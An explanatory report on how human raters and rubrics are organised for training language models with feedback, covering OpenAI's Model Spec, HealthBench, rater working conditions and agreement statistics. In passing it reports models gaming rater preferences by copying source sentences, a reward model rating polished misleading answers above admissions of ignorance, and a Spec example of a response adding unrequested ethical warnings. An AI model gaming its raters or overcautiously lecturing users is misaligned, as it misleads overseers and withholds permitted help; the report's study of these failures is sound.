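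Later experience at OpenAI suggests the same. The company publishes the Model Spec, a long document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that one recurring reason for revising it is that staff find passages that can reasonably be read in different ways, leading to different behavior. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the ones it missed. This is a company's account of its own practice, not a controlled study, but it draws on two years of work on the Spec, to which dozens of people have contributed text.

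Rules also go out of date because models improve. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI explains that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A rater who still checked for answers given without working would spend time on a problem that had mostly gone away.

### Criteria written by physicians

Common sense was enough to settle the egg and bleach disputes, but some clauses need an author who knows the field. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research on medical AI, 262 physicians across 60 countries took part.

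Physicians can add criteria to a rubric that general raters might miss. In an invented example, a parent writes that their baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give. A general rater who looks for accuracy and clarity will favor the response with the right dose. A physician would add a criterion for asking the baby's age, because a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical assessment. If the rubric gives 3 points for the right dose, 2 for clear language and 10 for asking the age, a clear and accurate response that doesn't ask earns 5 of the 15 points.

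Real models have shown the weakness in this example. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing context, and that performance dropped by a third in the worst cases. These results describe models from 2025 and earlier, but they still illustrate why a developer would want criteria specific to each conversation, since a model can satisfy a general instruction to be accurate without asking for the context it needs.

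Once the physician has written the criterion, a general rater can check whether a response asks the baby's age. But applying a criterion such as "describes the drug interactions correctly" takes the same knowledge as writing it, so a general rater can't do it.

A rubric written by one expert also needs review by a second. A developer can ask another physician whether each criterion belongs in the rubric and, separately, whether a particular response meets it. If the physicians disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, the criterion's wording is probably unclear. If they disagree about whether it belongs, clearer wording won't help, and the developer has to choose between two medical opinions or keep both. The weights need the same check, because physicians can agree on all the criteria but weight them differently.

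### The Model Spec as guidance for raters

In *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and raters ("AI trainers") who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI describes the Spec's main audience as human and lists its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not raters. It adds that the Spec describes the behavior it wants and leaves out much of how it produces that behavior. These statements don't establish whether raters still work from the Spec, from guidelines based on it, or from something else.

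Raters could not work from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) without further guidance. The October 2025 version opens with an overview for human readers, and the rest is instructions to the model with some commentary. Raters have to judge which of two responses comes closer to following those instructions, and often both fall short.

The Spec's levels of authority could help with that. Its root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions. Last come what the Spec calls "guidelines", a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this section, which are defaults that context alone can override. If one response breaks a root rule against helping with serious harm and the other breaks a default about style, a rater could reasonably prefer the second. The levels also prevent some mistakes. When a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate,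 the request overrides the default against swearing, so a rater should not mark the response down for swearing.

OpenAI's way of choosing examples is worth copying. The Model Spec uses a few short examples, usually pairing a compliant and a non-compliant response to a difficult prompt near the line between them. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan, while the other begins by raising ethical questions that the user should address. Both are polite and well informed, so the pair isolates the point the rule is about.

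OpenAI also has a useful test for a rule, which is whether someone who reads it can write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rule. A developer can try this with raters before a pilot. One rater writes two responses, one that just satisfies a new clause and one that just breaks it, and a second rater tries to tell which is which. If the second rater can't, the clause needs more work.

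The Spec is also a public example of versioning, with each version identified by date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize what changed in each update. In September 2025, the company renamed the top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System", which had previously been equal to it. The update of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. A rater returning from a month's leave could read such a summary in a minute but would struggle to find the same changes in the full text.

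OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Anyone who writes rater guidelines this way should tell the raters, who may otherwise excuse a fault because every response they see has it.

### The format of the question

Raters can give different answers to the same item when only the format of the question changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 raters from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses in two ways. In one task they graded each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both responses and chose the better one or neither. Each pair went to two raters, who did both tasks at different times and in a different order. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

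This experiment found little difference in reliability between comparisons and grades, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. Two raters made the same choice on 59% of pairs when they compared the responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred the choice from separate grades. On the full scales, which also count how large a difference each rater saw, chance-corrected agreement was slightly higher for grades (0.48) than for comparisons (0.43).

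The two formats nevertheless produced different data. The same rater made the same choice in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different raters agreed within one format. Raters chose the opposite response in the other format 12% of the time. The pairs that caused large disagreements also differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean identical lists.

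Some of the 40% mismatch is ordinary inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have raters repeat a task in the same format, so it is unclear how much the format caused. With only two raters per pair, chance also affects which pairs look disputed. Even so, a pilot should use the same format as the main project. Otherwise, the developer may rewrite clauses to settle disputes that would not have arisen in the main project, and miss others that will.

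Switching formats did not resolve the disputed pairs either. When Dsouza and Kovatchev added the grades to the comparisons, giving four judgments per pair, agreement on those pairs rose from far below chance to slightly below chance. A developer would still need to have them adjudicated or accept that opinion is divided.

### What raters believe about the model

A rater's choice can also depend on what they think the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but if training produces a car that drives only fairly well, that preference can lead it to drive off the cliff.

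Their model of how raters choose resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with a different score for each option:

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = σ(α(B₁ − B₂))

B is the total advantage of the steps in a path, with later steps counting for less. A step's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average at that point. The rater works this out by imagining how the agent will behave afterwards. The number α measures how closely the rater's choices follow these totals. An earlier model assumed that raters imagine a perfect agent. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with whatever agent the rater has in mind.

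Suppose a risky step leads to a decision that earns 1 point if the agent gets it right and loses 1 if it gets it wrong, while a safe step earns nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, the risky step earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. A rater who believes p is 0.9 expects the risky step to earn 0.8 points and prefers it. If the trained agent is right only 40% of the time, the step loses 0.2 points on average, and the rater has taught the agent to take the worse step.

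Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected reward. Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without error and that the agent obeys every preference, so the bound is a worst case under idealized conditions and doesn't predict the loss in a real project.

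Their study with human participants found that telling people different things about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results than assuming a more realistic one. Ideally, raters would have in mind the best agent that training on these comparisons could produce, which may be better than the current model but is probably well short of perfect. Nobody knows exactly how good that agent will be, but the guidelines can at least give every rater the same assumption about it.

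This matters most when raters judge part of a longer task, because the model can still make mistakes in the rest of it. For example, a rater may have to choose between a coding agent's plan to rebuild a database and its plan to make a small change that it can undo. If the guidelines don't include how often the agent completes such a rebuild, one rater will assume that it succeeds and another that it fails, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

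## Keeping the collaboration going

Even with good guidelines, raters may not judge what the researchers had in mind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this at OpenAI when they trained a language model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Raters from Scale AI chose the best of four summaries. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale handled quality control.

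Raters preferred the finished model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

OpenAI told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so the raters partly delivered what OpenAI had asked for. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was quick. Scale's quality control could easily have missed this shortcut, because it tested freelancers on items where several of its own trusted raters agreed. If the trusted raters took the shortcut, freelancers who took it too would have scored well. New judgments also went into training almost immediately, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater by the time Scale identified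 that rater.

### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made two main changes in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check the work before training, and they dealt with the raters directly.

The researchers first judged many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed their disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. During the project, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes discuss disputed comparisons on a video call. They earned an hourly wage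 regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). In 2019, researchers had agreed with each other on Reddit summaries 61% of the time, but with raters only 38% or 46% of the time. The earlier paper's text gives 46%, but its detailed results give 38% and list 46% as the agreement between raters.

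These percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. A rough correction for chance is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| | Researchers with raters | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four summaries | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 2020, better of two summaries | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally in both years, so the raters probably didn't improve much because the task got easier. But the 77% comes only from comparisons between summaries by a single model. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, or 0.46 after the correction, which is still a large gain. They also changed the vendors, the rating website and the selection of raters at the same time, so we can't credit the gain to close contact alone.

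The 2019 raters may also have been less mistaken than they seemed. They had preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary 89% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign that they were judging the wrong thing. In 2020 the trained raters had the same preference, so Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 cases where it was strongest. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The human-written summaries came from the highlights on news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The raters therefore had good reasons for their preference on news, but on Reddit posts the trained raters gave simple copying poor marks, unlike the 2019 raters.

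OpenAI kept this kind of contact with the about 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a shared chat room for questions. The contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so even a careful rater who missed the change would have applied the wrong standard.

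### Anthropic's lighter arrangement

Anthropic supervised its raters much less closely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It recruited most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At first, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Researchers read samples of the raters' conversations with the model and kept working with those who wrote well and raised varied topics, because they expected such people to judge responses well too. They did not select raters based on agreement.

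Anthropic did stay in touch with this group through Slack and email, mainly to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems. For example, when raters reported that one type of model took longer to respond, Anthropic raised the pay for those conversations.

Researchers later judged about 320 of the same comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. The same correction for chance reduces that to 0.26, close to OpenAI's result in 2019. Anthropic suspected that this sample was unusually hard, and open conversation is a different task from summarizing. Still, raters who define "helpful" for themselves will probably match the researchers less often than raters who have trained on the researchers' examples.

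The data was still useful. A reward model trained on it chose the better response 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average of 75% for people. Its most confident mistakes were about honesty, where it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Similarly, the raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, but feedback on a few of these choices might have taught them to click the links.

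### A working routine

A developer can combine these arrangements into a routine. Stiennon and colleagues tested their procedure only as a whole, so there is little evidence for its individual parts.

| Part | What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Has new raters judge items that researchers have already judged, and shows them the reasons | Part of the 2020 package |
| Paid training time | Pays raters to learn the guidelines and each new version | Part of the 2020 package for initial training; no separate test |
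| Question channel | Answers within a working day and adds useful answers to the guidelines | Uncovered a pay problem at Anthropic; effect on ratings unknown |
| Calibration sessions | Has raters judge the same items alone, then discuss them | OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on items they had discussed, against 65–80% otherwise |
| Individual feedback | Gives every rater some shared items and goes through the disagreements | Part of the 2020 package |
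| Appeals | Lets a rater challenge a mark before someone who did not give it | None |
| Retention | Moves good raters to the next project | Saves on screening; effect on ratings unknown |

The 95% in the table should be interpreted carefully, because people can reach agreement through pressure as well as persuasion. Raters should therefore record their choices before a calibration session, and the developer should keep those records. Suppose eight raters split five to three over a response, and all eight support the majority after talking. The second vote is more useful if someone pointed out a factual error, but the first is more useful if the most senior rater simply insisted. The developer can check which happened by having the raters judge a similar item separately a week later. Raters who have learned something will apply it even when the senior rater is absent.

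Individual feedback works best when a rater can see examples. Stiennon and colleagues gave each rater about 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. This showed how often each rater agreed with others and, more usefully, provided specific disagreements to discuss. The agreement rate alone is a poor basis for dismissing a rater quickly. A rater who judges 200 comparisons a week, with 15% from the shared pool, has 30 shared items. If their true agreement rate is 75%, the weekly figure will often fall between about 60% and 90%. After four weeks, the margin on the combined figure shrinks to about eight points either way.

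Low scores are better used to decide which raters to talk to first, because even a reliable low score doesn't show that someone's ratings are useless. OpenAI fired its lowest-performing raters, but when Stiennon and colleagues left raters with poorer agreement out of the training data, the reward model did not improve.

Raters should be able to appeal their marks, because reviewers make mistakes too and even an expert's answer key contains errors. An appeal should go to someone other than the original reviewer, and the rater should see the reason for the mark. If an appeal succeeds, the developer should correct the answer key as well as the score, since other raters have probably lost marks on the same item.

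Paid training has to continue after onboarding because the guidelines keep changing. If a new version takes 20 minutes to read and the developer pays only for completed comparisons, raters lose money by reading it carefully.

Keeping experienced raters also saves money. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a vendor has to pay for answers to quality-control questions and for discarded work by poor raters. In a short project, these judgments can easily outnumber the ones used in training. A developer that keeps good raters can spread that cost across several projects.

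Raters also need a way to raise an alarm. During the 2019 project, a coding error reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. Raters had followed instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to produce nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop a training run that has gone wrong, much as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

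### Vendors between the developer and the rater

OpenAI could hold office hours for a few dozen raters in 2020. Its projects are now much larger, and vendors manage the people on them. In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, on the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses, partly to make the model less sycophantic. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarizes the report, contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then criticize several responses and grade each from one to seven.

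OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information from the conversations before people review them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, it does so only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

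The Insider adds that the vendor Mercor organizes the OpenAI work through a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, so a question about the guidelines may have to pass through other companies before it reaches anyone who can change them. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, one Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. That is one anonymous person's view, but a working channel for questions should catch this kind of fault.

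*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document showing that some of OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. If each of 10,000 people asks one question a month and each answer takes ten minutes, the developer needs only about ten full-time staff to answer them. It would need fewer if raters could search earlier answers, though it would have to remove users' details from any conversation that raters quoted.

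Google uses a similar chain. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, the company whose raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, for an article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). One rater said her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, first heard that quality mattered more than speed, but a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". A third worker said that in meetings to settle differing ratings, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the paper that such discussion can improve accuracy but that people with more status or motivation may sway the result.

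Google replied that raters work for its suppliers and repeated that their ratings do not directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Ten interviews can show that some people had these experiences, but not how common they were among a workforce that once included almost 2,000 senior raters.

The article also shows why raters need to know the reasons for a change. In 2025 new guidelines from GlobalLogic allowed a model to repeat a slur that the user had written, as long as it didn't introduce one itself. One rater thought this loosened the rules. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added exceptions to its prohibited use policy for cases with substantial public benefit. A rater who sees only the new instruction can't tell whether the company has changed its standard or explained it better, and may apply the instruction too broadly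 or resist it.

The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, but only 30% were paid for that time. The union campaigns on these issues, and "data workers" is a broader group than raters of AI responses, so the percentages may not hold for any particular rating project.

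Two other accounts draw on only three workers in total. In 2026 bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed two anonymous workers. One said that her client drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay when she ran over, and that team leaders rarely answered questions on Slack. The other lost his work without notice when a two-year project for the Russian company Yandex ended, though he had found its team leaders supportive until then. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who produced mathematical training data for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. He did two hours of unpaid onboarding, received replies from bots and eventually lost his account, and Outlier would not give him specific details.

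### What these conditions may do to the data

None of these accounts measures whether poor working conditions made the ratings worse. The union claims in its report that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems, but its survey covered workers' experiences and did not test their judgments. Some effects on ratings are more plausible than others, and some would be much easier to detect.

Time limits probably affect fact-checking most. A rater who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read two 500-word responses. A 30-minute limit then leaves 26 minutes for checking and deciding, while a 15-minute limit leaves 11, so halving the limit cuts that time by more than half. A limit that leaves no time to search could lose much of the gain that Liu and colleagues saw from their full procedure. The developer can test this by giving randomly chosen batches a longer limit and comparing error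 rates on items with known answers.

When guidelines contradict each other and nobody answers questions, raters are likely to rely on their own opinions, as they probably did in the hate speech experiment when they had only a short definition. Raters who worry about losing their work after one bad mark may instead guess what the reviewer would say, which would raise agreement but make the ratings less informative.

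#### Raters who use AI

Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that they were not allowed to use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts show that some contractors use AI despite the ban, but not how common this is.

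Cox connects raters' use of AI to model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on text that other models wrote. That risk applies when raters submit written work, such as criticisms of a response. When a rater only chooses between two responses, the more direct problem is that an AI's preference is recorded as a human's. A developer may be paying for human judgments to find where AI judges go wrong, and those ratings would hide the errors.

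Agreement rates won't reveal a rater who secretly passes the work to an AI. In the *TaP* comparisons, AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. One internal document forbids them to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would help people hide it.

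This secrecy makes some sense, but it also makes an appeal almost impossible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 80 of them but also suspect 10% of the other 900. Of the 170 suspects, 90 are then innocent. A developer could ask each suspect to judge a few new items on a call and explain their choices, which would test their judgment without revealing what raised the suspicion. The developer should also ask why people turn to AI. The contractor who admitted using it said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Slower targets might help such a person more than better surveillance would.

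#### Random and hostile choices

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst response. They wanted to sabotage the training but doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating. A calculation with the Bradley-Terry formula supports that doubt if the sabotage is spread evenly.

Suppose 95% of honest votes favor response A, which gives a score gap of 2.94. If one vote in ten is random, A's share falls to 90.5% and the gap to 2.25. If one vote in ten instead goes to the response the rater thinks is worse, A's share falls to 86% and the gap to 1.82. Response A still wins clearly, but the reward model learns a weaker preference than people have.

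A hostile rater can do more damage where few people share the work. Anthropic's 20 most prolific raters produced an average of about 4% of the data each, and a specialist field might have only two or three raters. Collecting several votes on each item helps. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice among three raters instead of a single rater's, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But they usually collected only one judgment per comparison so they could get more comparisons for the same money, and most bad votes would therefore have gone straight into training.

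Shared items make it easy to spot a rater who always chooses at random or always reverses their honest choice. If honest raters agree with each other 72% of the time, they will agree with the random rater 50% of the time and with the reversing rater 28% of the time. But they will still agree about 68% of the time with a rater who reverses one choice in ten, and a month of shared items isn't enough to reliably distinguish that from ordinary disagreement.

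#### Losing experienced raters

When a project ends abruptly, the developer loses people who know its difficult cases. However, the evidence that experience improves ratings is limited. Anthropic thought the quality of its raters probably improved during one project, but the group was also changing, and it did not measure the effect. It also suspected that people who had done the task many times might hold more esoteric conversations with the model. Raters who stay for a long time can also become strained or shift their standards, so a developer should keep checking their work. A developer that has to end a project can give raters notice and pay them to write up the cases they found hardest, which would preserve some of what they know.

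### Whether close contact teaches raters to echo researchers

If researchers train raters on their own answers, correct them when they differ and dismiss those who differ most, high agreement may show only that the raters have learned to copy the researchers. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, and *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on AI, makes a similar point about InstructGPT. It observes that "human labour also needs reinforcing", and that OpenAI's description of onboarding its raters could almost be about training the model.

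Some projects aim for this. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, these raters extended the designers' judgment, so 77% agreement is a fair measure of success, though it does not show that the researchers' idea of a good summary was right.

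Some evidence suggests that contact with the researchers did not give InstructGPT's raters unusual tastes. Unscreened raters who had produced none of the training data liked the new model about as much. But this comparison can't rule out preferences shared by the vendors' whole workforce.

The objection is much stronger when raters are supposed to supply something the researchers lack. A pharmacist who learns to match the researchers' answers about drug interactions is no longer a useful check on their work. Stiennon and colleagues similarly acknowledge that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard where people may disagree about what a model should do. In those cases, they write, people from the groups the technology affects should help define good behavior and work as raters.

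Developers can still stay in close contact with such raters, as long as they don't reveal which responses they themselves prefer. They can explain the task, fix a confusing screen, pay for training and answer questions about procedure. Anthropic's Slack channel, which dealt mainly with pay and practical problems, is closer to this kind of contact than OpenAI's feedback on individual choices. For a panel that represents the public, even a calibration session could do harm, because it would push people to agree when the developer needs to know how they differ.

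Even raters whose job is to apply the researchers' judgment need to be able to change it. If OpenAI had trained its raters to prefer the human-written news summaries, agreement would have risen, but the reward model would have learned to favor summaries with missing points and unsupported claims. Its researchers avoided this because they read the raters' explanations before deciding who was wrong.

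## Measuring how far raters agree

An agreement rate is the share of items on which two people make the same judgment. For example, OpenAI reported in 2020 that its raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time. With more than two raters, a developer averages over every pair of people who judged the same item. If three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is one-third.

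The same votes can produce quite different agreement rates, depending on how agreement is counted. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had three experts judge each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but all three agreed on only 57.8% of the comparisons.

### Allowing for chance

The rough correction for chance in OpenAI's summary projects assumed that guessers pick every option equally often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, has the same form but estimates chance agreement from the raters' own habits:

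κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement rate. The chance rate, pₑ, is how often the two would agree if each gave every answer as often as they actually did, but scattered their answers over the items at random. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
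| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

If two raters agree on 75 of 100 comparisons, their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.75. One rater chooses response A 60% of the time and the other 55%. By chance, both would choose A with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 and both would choose B with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so their expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.51. Cohen's kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49, which means the raters achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

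Cohen's kappa is for two raters who judge the same items, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' version when everyone judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha when they don't. On most rating projects only some items go to several people, so alpha is usually the better fit. It is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement the developer observes, and Dₑ is the disagreement it would see if it paired up all the votes at random. In the example, the raters disagree on 25% of comparisons, and their 200 votes are 115 for A and 85 for B. Two votes drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 115 × 85 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.491. Alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.491 ≈ 0.49, the same as kappa here.

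Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. For numerical grades, developers often square the difference, so that a disagreement between 5 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 5 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa does the same for two raters.

Even weighted measures can understate how far people agree, because raters use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their grades that were extreme (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two raters who differ this much could rank the items almost identically and still seldom give the same grade. If only the order matters, a rank correlation is more informative.

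### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be very low even when raters seldom disagree. Suppose response A now always comes from a new model and B from an older one. Out of 100 comparisons, both raters choose A on 85 and both choose B on 2, and they split on the other 13 (8 one way and 5 the other). The agreement rate is 0.87. But one rater chooses A 93 times and the other 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.844. Kappa is 0.026 / 0.156, or about 0.17. Agreement is 12 percentage points higher than in the earlier example, but kappa is about two-thirds lower.

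Cohen's kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, if they put nearly all the items in the same category. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this the paradox of Cohen's kappa in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an AI assistant should use what it remembers about a user, has an extreme example. Two raters checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. If both had accepted every pair, expected chance agreement would have been 100% and kappa would have been undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

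Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, keeps the formula for kappa but changes the chance rate. For two answers it is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of votes for A. In the lopsided example π is 0.915, so pₑ is about 0.156 and AC1 is (0.87 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156) ≈ 0.85. Under Gwet's formula, chance agreement between two answers can never exceed 0.5, whereas under Cohen's it can approach 1.

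The choice of measure can change how a result sounds. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* covers four pairs of raters who agreed on 88–100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.57, which is "moderate" on a popular scale, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.76, or "substantial". The scale was designed for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

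Whether AC1 or kappa is more useful depends on what the developer wants to know. In the lopsided example, at least one rater preferred the older model on 15 comparisons, but both preferred it on only 2 of them. The raters barely agree about the exceptions, which isn't apparent from an AC1 of 0.85. Kappa is misleadingly low if the developer wants to know which model people generally prefer, but it is the more useful warning if the aim is to find the prompts on which the new model is worse.

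Kappa also depends on how the developer labels the responses. If the developer had assigned the letters A and B at random within each pair, each rater would have chosen A about half the time. Chance agreement would have been about 0.5, and the same votes would have given a kappa of about 0.74. Random letters are the better choice for measuring whether raters prefer the same response.

| Measure | When it fits | Balanced example | Lopsided example |
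|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | As a plain description, alongside the chance rate | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, same items, answers fairly balanced | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, missing votes, or grades | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gwet's AC1 | One answer dominates, with a separate check on the exceptions | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Kraus and Kroll advise using chance-corrected scores instead of percent agreement. Reporting both, along with the table of counts, is safer because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need. Readers also need to know how the developer chose the items, how many people judged each one, and how the developer handled ties. Results by subject are useful too, because agreement can vary between subjects. The research-report experts had a kappa of 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

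### Ties and published rates

How researchers handle ties can change an agreement rate by more than 15 points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. Pairs of them agreed on 63–67% of comparisons when a tie counted as an answer and on 81–82% when ties were left out, which removed about a third of the cases. The published counts imply that when at least one of two raters called a tie, both did so only about three times in ten.

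*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% agreement between people on the same test but an alpha of 0.478, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because 82.7% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.65 if the two sides won equally often. With three equally common answers, an alpha of 0.478 would correspond to about 65% agreement, so the alpha was probably calculated with ties included and the percentage without them.

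Raters also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used more ties tended to agree less with the group. The paper suggests that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. The lower agreement may also arise partly because a rater who often calls ties will often differ from a group that rarely does.

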